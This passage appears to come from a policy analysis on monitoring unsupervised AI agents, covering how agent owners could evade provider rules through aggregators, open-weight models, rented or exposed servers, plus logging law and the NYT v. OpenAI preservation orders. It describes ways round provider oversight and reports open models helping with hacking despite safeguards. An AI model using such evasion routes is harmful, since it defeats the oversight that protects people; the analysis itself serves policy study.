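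A customer can also avoid relying on one aggregator. 一色 runs a daily program that collects news and translates the titles of English research papers. It uses free models on OpenRouter, falling back first to a free service from the Japanese company Sakura Internet and then to a paid OpenRouter model. The program has run for about six months on free models alone. It is harmless, but the owner of a prohibited agent could use the same arrangement to survive a ban by one company, and an investigator might have no payment to trace.

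Some hosts will also be outside the country that makes the rule, and new ones can start easily because the models are free to download. A government could forbid domestic aggregators from sending requests to hosts that don't identify their customers, much as the 2024 proposal for cloud companies would have cut off careless foreign resellers. That would cover people who use an aggregator's default settings, but it wouldn't stop someone from opening an account directly with a foreign host.

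### Rented machines

An owner whom the hosts refuse can rent a machine and install the model on it, but this is expensive for a large model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists one version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 at 397 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 200 gigabytes, several times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. The owner would have to rent several data-centre chips and pay for them even while the agent was idle. A commercial host avoids this waste by serving many customers on the same chips.

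The cloud company could verify the renter's identity, but it normally can't see the prompts, and it can learn little from the machine's workload about whether a person is supervising the AI. Where customers install their own models, Goemans and colleagues think monitoring content might require technical advances, and they question whether doing so on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. A law could instead require renters to keep their own logs, but someone running a prohibited agent would have little reason to obey.

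When an autonomous agent uses an open-weight model running on private hardware, there is no inference provider that could be required to verify customers or log usage. Investigators would have to start from the agent's effects on other people, or from the websites and email services it used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less.

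### Confidential computing

Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, but an administrator with enough access could usually copy it from a machine's memory. Confidential computing is meant to make this impossible. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area of the chip.

Before sending any prompts, the customer's software checks what program the chip is running, a step called attestation. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program in the protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the fingerprint matches the program the customer expects, the customer's software encrypts its prompts so that only the protected area can read them, then sends them. The host can bill for the computing but can't read the prompts or the answers.

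A host that can't read prompts could still comply with a law requiring it to identify customers and record when they used the service, but not with one requiring it to store prompts. This protects privacy more than zero data retention, under which the provider can read prompts and could start storing them if a law required it to.

A legislature that wanted content logs could prohibit confidential inference, but hospitals and law firms would lose a useful protection. A better option might be for the program to write an encrypted log inside the protected area, with a court or another independent body holding the key. Customers and regulators could use attestation to check exactly what the program recorded. This would suit a host that runs the same program for everyone. It would work badly on rented machines, where customers install their own software, unless the cloud company accepted only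 approved programs. Goemans and colleagues list the state of confidential computing and the overhead of monitoring content among the unsolved problems.

### How far open models are behind

If open models were much worse at running agents, rules for closed providers might be enough. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and about 7 points. The gap doesn't seem to be closing, but the change is too small to show that it is growing, because the scores are uncertain. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a range from 148 to 159.

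A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because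 they lost track of a long task. For other kinds of agent, losing track of long tasks would matter more than lacking hacking skill.

| Test | Date of estimate | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
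| Hacking index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models at hacking. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The results also can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that the two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

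More recent results show that open models can do demanding work as agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. For ordinary business use, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. This is the judgement of market analysts, not the result of a controlled test, but an agent that answers email or fixes small software bugs needs much less capability than the Firefox attacks did.

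Users can also make up some of the difference by letting a model work for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Open models are often cheap enough for this. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about one-twelfth as much as GPT-5.5, according to Fortune (2026), so an owner who used 2.5 times as many tokens would still pay about a fifth as much.

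A lag of months is short compared with a ban meant to last for years. Suppose a five-year ban covers agents above a level of ability that only the best closed models have reached when it begins. If open models stay seven months behind, closed providers control that level of ability for the first seven months, and anyone can get it elsewhere for the remaining 53. Closed providers would always control the newest abilities for a while, which AISI sees as time for defenders to prepare. But if the ban covered unsupervised agents of any ability, closed providers wouldn't have control even for the first seven months, because open models can already run such agents.

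### How much traffic goes to open models

Aubakirova and colleagues analysed metadata from billions of requests, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Open-weight models' share of tokens grew to about a third by the end of that period. The increases after each new model's release lasted beyond the first weeks, which suggests people were using the models for real work, not just trying them out.

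Some of the researchers work for OpenRouter, and they describe its traffic as representative, which seems doubtful. People who want to compare or switch models have a good reason to use an aggregator, while a company that only uses Claude can buy it from Anthropic. Open models' share of all AI traffic could therefore be much lower than their share on OpenRouter. On the other hand, the study leaves out everyone who runs a model on a rented machine or at home.

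Newer figures are higher. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that open models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, up from 13% in April. They accounted for 14% of the spending, so a token from an open model cost on average about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. Cheap or free models can raise the token count without attracting many more users. According to 一色, one free model reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter within days of its release. None of these figures measure how many agents use open models or how many of those agents have a supervisor.

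### Servers that anyone can find

*Silent Brothers* (January 2026) is a rare study of models that people run themselves. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with Censys, which scans the internet for reachable computers. They looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting.

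Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries. Most were not permanent services. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while the 13% seen more than 100 times accounted for 76% of all sightings. Many ran small models, most often with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the survey provides little evidence about who could run something like GLM-5.3. About 48% advertised tool calling, which means the model can generate tool calls, but not that anyone has connected it to tools.

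The survey counts servers that are open to strangers but doesn't measure how much people use them or for what. It also misses every server whose owner kept the default setting, so the number of private installations is probably much larger.

The researchers couldn't classify the network behind 16–19% of the servers, depending on the method. Even when the owner is known, someone else may be using the model. Anyone who finds an open server can run an agent on it for free, while the owner pays for the electricity. As with stolen API keys, tracing the agent to its model might lead an investigator to the home of someone who had only changed a setting. SentinelLABS notes that cloud companies can shut down a server on their own machines, but that there may be no one with similar power over a server in a home.

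### Whether rules would drive users to open models

Critics can argue that rules for closed providers would push prohibited agents to hosts that nobody monitors. The owner of an ordinary agent would give up little by moving. OpenRouter's analysts, cited by Fortune, say that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. An identity check would add another reason to switch, and people with something to hide would be the most likely to switch because of it. Closed providers would then know more about their lawful customers but have fewer records of the agents the rules were meant to stop.

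Defenders can reply that the rules would still cover the strongest models, which matter most for dangerous work. Some users value those models enough to accept restrictions. For example, Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, switched from Claude Fable 5 to other closed American models even though it had open models of its own.

The evidence on whether identity checks would drive customers to other hosts is indirect. In August 2026, nine out of ten teams that had used Fable 5 through Vercel's gateway reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Claude Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model. This suggests that many customers look for a cheaper model from the same company before switching to another company. But these teams were responding to prices, and a customer avoiding an identity check would gain nothing by choosing another model from the company that required it.

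The June order against Anthropic is not clearly a better test, because although all its customers lost two models for 18 days, they could still use Anthropic's older models. The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter, many of which are open-weight, also began too early for the order to have caused it. In June, NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* dated their lead over American models to the start of the year and attributed it to lower prices. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* counts the week of 5–11 October as the 24th in a row that they led, which implies that the lead began in late April.

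The one clear case of a restriction moving a user to an open model involved a lawful user. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July attack because commercial models refused to analyse its logs. A better study would follow customers who failed or refused an identity check and record which models they used next. Aggregators could do this for their own customers without reading prompts, since they already log which models each account uses.

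On this evidence, rules that covered only closed providers would do little to limit ordinary unsupervised agents, though they could delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities by some months. Extending the rules to commercial hosts and aggregators would affect an agent's owner much more, because the owner would then have to find a host abroad, rent a machine or run a weaker model at home.

Having employees check customers would also be harder for hosts to afford than for Anthropic. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A host whose customers spend a dollar or two can't pay an employee to spend 20 minutes checking each one, so it would probably rely on automated checks, stop serving small customers or raise its prices.

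## The court order to keep ChatGPT logs, and the law on mass retention

Software can store conversations automatically, so a logging duty takes much less staff time than checking every customer. More of the burden falls on users, because other people may later want to read what the provider has kept. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came from a copyright suit that had nothing to do with agents, but it shows that litigation can extend how long a provider keeps a large store of conversations.

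### The order of May 2025

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles. One question in the case is how often ChatGPT repeats those articles to users, and the evidence is in the users' conversations. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of those conversations. She asked whether the company could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

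By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) then directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people.

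District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some users may have done so, but the order also covered deleted chats unrelated to copyright, such as a conversation about an illness.

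The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. API customers with zero-data-retention agreements were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts. Private individuals therefore had less protection than many large companies.

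The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, most of which look like news sites.

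OpenAI said in October that it was still holding data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open them. The data probably go back to April because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats deleted in April were still on its systems when the order arrived.

### The demand for 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine conversations that OpenAI had never planned to delete. The table shows how the numbers changed.

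| Date | Request or order | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The Times's first demand, according to OpenAI | 1.4 billion |
| July 2025 | The publishers' request to the court | 120 million |
| November 2025 | Wang's order | 20 million |
| March 2026 | Wang's second order | A further 88 million |

OpenAI had proposed the sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. In October 2025 it offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, because even unrelated conversations could matter to OpenAI's defence that its copying was lawful "fair use".

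In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that at least 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. It cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, contained relevant output. The publishers denied having conceded that the rest were irrelevant.

Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he thought the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the publishers' use of the data were enough of a safeguard. He also ruled that a court doesn't have to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein replied that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI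 their data voluntarily.

Removing the identifying details was difficult because a conversation can identify someone without naming her, if she describes her job, her town and her illness. Software that removes all such details may also remove what the reader needs to know. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. In their request for sanctions, the publishers quote Wang as calling the data "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

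Anonymization would also be a problem for an investigator looking for a prohibited agent, who eventually needs to know whose agent it is. The provider could replace names with codes and keep the key, but then the data would be anonymous only to people without the key.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied with the order and says access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant data. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, created before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on a way to remove identifying details from these logs too.

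### What the case means for a logging law

OpenAI kept these conversations for its own business, and the publishers then sought them as evidence about copyright. A divorcing spouse, an employer or another government agency could similarly seek records kept under a safety law. A provider's promises wouldn't prevent this. OpenAI's promise to delete chats, for example, had an exception for legal duties. A legislature could do more by prohibiting other uses of the logs, much as US law bars the use of people's census answers as evidence against them.

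The case also shows that storing data doesn't make it easy to search. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI keeps its logs in a searchable form for 30 days before deleting or compressing them, and that at least 24 times it compressed tens of billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable. OpenAI's witness had told the court that the company had no tool for searching a large set of logs and building one would be expensive. The publishers later learned of a set of 78 million de-identified conversations and argue that OpenAI could search it all along. A logging law would need to specify how quickly a provider must be able to find an account's records. Otherwise, the provider could comply by keeping an archive that nobody can use.

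It can also be hard to check whether a company has kept what it was told to keep. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting its ability to search. Nine months after issuing the order, Wang called OpenAI's compliance an "ongoing issue". The wider suit was still awaiting a ruling in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A regulator supervising dozens of inference providers would need the power to inspect their systems.

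### How long providers keep conversations

OpenAI said in 2025 that it keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days. It removes API prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days. It may keep deleted chats and API data longer if the law requires it, and may also keep deleted chats longer for security reasons.

Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms also required it to erase conversations within 30 days of the user deleting them, but let it keep conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. If its systems flagged a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google kept prompts sent through its Gemini API for 55 days to look for abuse. Flagged content is therefore already kept longer than ordinary content, though the longer retention would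 rarely apply to an unsupervised agent.

A six-month logging mandate would increase the API content OpenAI holds at any time about sixfold. It would also affect zero data retention much more than the 2025 order did, because OpenAI would have to create records of conversations it had promised never to store, whereas the order barred it from deleting records. Exempting customers with zero data retention agreements would leave a gap, though a fairly small one if providers offered those agreements only to businesses they had checked.

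### European law

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has repeatedly rejected laws that require companies to keep records about everyone. A 2006 directive made telephone and internet companies store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down the directive because it covered people with no connection to serious crime and didn't adequately limit who could see the data.

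In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court applied similar reasoning to national laws. A country could not require general retention even to fight serious crime, but it could require targeted retention, for example of data about people linked to such crime by objective evidence. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed general retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security. It also allowed companies to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime, and it set looser limits on keeping basic identity details.

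A short storage period isn't enough to make general retention lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten. The court relaxed its position on IP addresses in a second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling in 2024. Companies may keep these addresses even to help identify people who infringe copyright online, provided they store them separately from other data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

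These cases concern telecommunications, so they apply to AI providers only by analogy. But the data in them didn't include message content, which the court considers more sensitive. A duty to store everyone's prompts to find unsupervised agents would probably fail in court, especially as leaving an agent unattended is hardly a serious crime in itself. A duty to keep account names and network addresses would be more likely to survive a challenge.

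The AI Act has a narrower requirement, which applies to high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and their providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A July 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A personal agent that sorts its owner's email would not normally be high-risk.

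For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires the log to record who verified the results. This record is kept where the supervision takes place, which an inference provider usually can't see. A similar duty for agents would be useful in a law on autonomy, because an inspector could ask an agent's owner who checked a payment without collecting everyone's prompts.

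### American law

The US Constitution gives people less protection for records that businesses hold than for records they keep themselves. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a suspect's bank records without a warrant. The bank kept such records under the Bank Secrecy Act, but the Supreme Court held that he had no protected privacy interest in them because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same principle to the telephone numbers a person dials.

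The Supreme Court limited this principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant. The court held that they needed one, because the records gave a detailed picture of his movements and people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. It called the decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned the rights of the business. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details in a register and show it to police on demand. The court struck down the on-demand inspections because hotels could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they complied. It did not object to the duty to keep the register.

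Congress could therefore probably require AI providers to keep account records, as long as the providers could challenge a demand to see them. The times and network addresses of an account's use resemble the phone numbers in *Smith*. Prompts are more like letters or emails, and in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court required a warrant for the content of emails. But none of these cases involved conversations with an AI model, and a judge could still reason, as Stein did, that users give their prompts to the company voluntarily. Stein's case was also a civil suit between private parties, in which no warrant was needed. Even if the police needed a warrant for the conversations, an opponent in a lawsuit might still be able to obtain them.

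A rule requiring providers to scan every logged conversation might also face a constitutional challenge that voluntary scanning would not. Courts can treat a private company's search as the government's own if the government requires or strongly encourages it, as the Supreme Court did with drug tests by railway companies in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The Cato Institute notes that the bank-reporting statute lets the Treasury designate a bank as an "agent of the United States Government", and warns that broad AI rules might quietly give AI companies a similar role.

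### China's real-name and log rules

China already combines user identification with record keeping. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Services such as messaging and online publishing must also verify users' identities, often through a phone number registered to an identity document. Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities.

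The system shows that a government can impose these duties on a very large number of users. It is weaker evidence that the duties would expose unsupervised agents. The log rule covers network operations and security incidents, and doesn't clearly require a full copy of every conversation. China's restrictions on OpenClaw relied on employers, not on providers' logs. The real-name rules also make it risky to ask a political question in a country that punishes dissent, which is a much greater burden on users than the inconvenience of registering.

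### Whether people change what they ask

The best evidence that surveillance discourages people from looking up lawful information predates chatbots. In June 2013, newspapers revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects then fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017) found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

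Neither study was an experiment, and interest in a subject can change for other reasons. But the timing fits. Few people who read an encyclopaedia article about terrorism are planning an attack, so most of those who stopped reading were probably doing nothing wrong.

The effect on AI users could be larger, because people tell a chatbot much more than they reveal by opening an article. It could also be smaller if people don't think about logs while they type. The preservation order was well publicized, yet OpenAI now reports over a billion weekly users. That suggests the order didn't drive people away in large numbers, but it doesn't show whether users stopped asking about certain subjects.

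Cato also expects retention periods to grow, because regulators who find AI logs useful may push for the five years that banks must keep their records. A legislature could guard against this by writing a maximum period into the law as well as a minimum.

### Designs that keep less

A provider could keep only metadata, which would be enough to trace a known account or to look for accounts that share software. But an investigator could no longer search for a sentence that an agent had published, which would have been the easiest way to find the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The investigator also could not learn what an agent had been told to do. Metadata can still reveal private information, since the times of a person's requests can show when they work and sleep.

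Keeping content for a short time is enough for these searches when someone notices the harm quickly. With 30 days of content, a provider could answer a complaint made the next morning, but not one about an incident that stayed hidden as long as the Medicare breach. Freezing an account's records reduces the loss, though it can't recover anything the provider erased before the complaint. US law already lets the government require a communications provider to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while the government seeks permission to read them. The October 2025 order similarly limited further preservation to certain accounts.

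Aggregated analysis looks for patterns without showing staff individual conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model names and describes each group. The system discards groups that involve too few people, and another model checks that the descriptions reveal nothing private. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct topics about 94% of the time. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts that were generating spam with similar prompts.

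A system like Clio would help a regulator estimate how common some kinds of agent are, and it could expose a business that ran thousands of them. But it would hide a single unusual agent, as would the similar protections in Anthropic's study of agents. Acting against one customer would still require reading that customer's conversations. Users may object to this even when the provider's purpose is legitimate. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

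Requiring a warrant limits who can read the logs, but not how much the provider stores. Officials would need evidence against a particular account first, so they could not search everyone's conversations for a prohibited agent and would rarely discover one that nobody had complained about. Obtaining a warrant also takes time, and the requirement would not protect the logs from a thief or, without a separate rule, from an order in a civil suit.

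These designs work best together. A law could require providers to keep identity details and metadata for six months and content for 30 days, and to freeze an account's content after a credible complaint. Officials would need a warrant to read it. Investigators would lose old transcripts and most chances of finding an agent that had harmed nobody. The second loss is limited, because even a complete transcript often doesn't show whether a person was supervising the agent.
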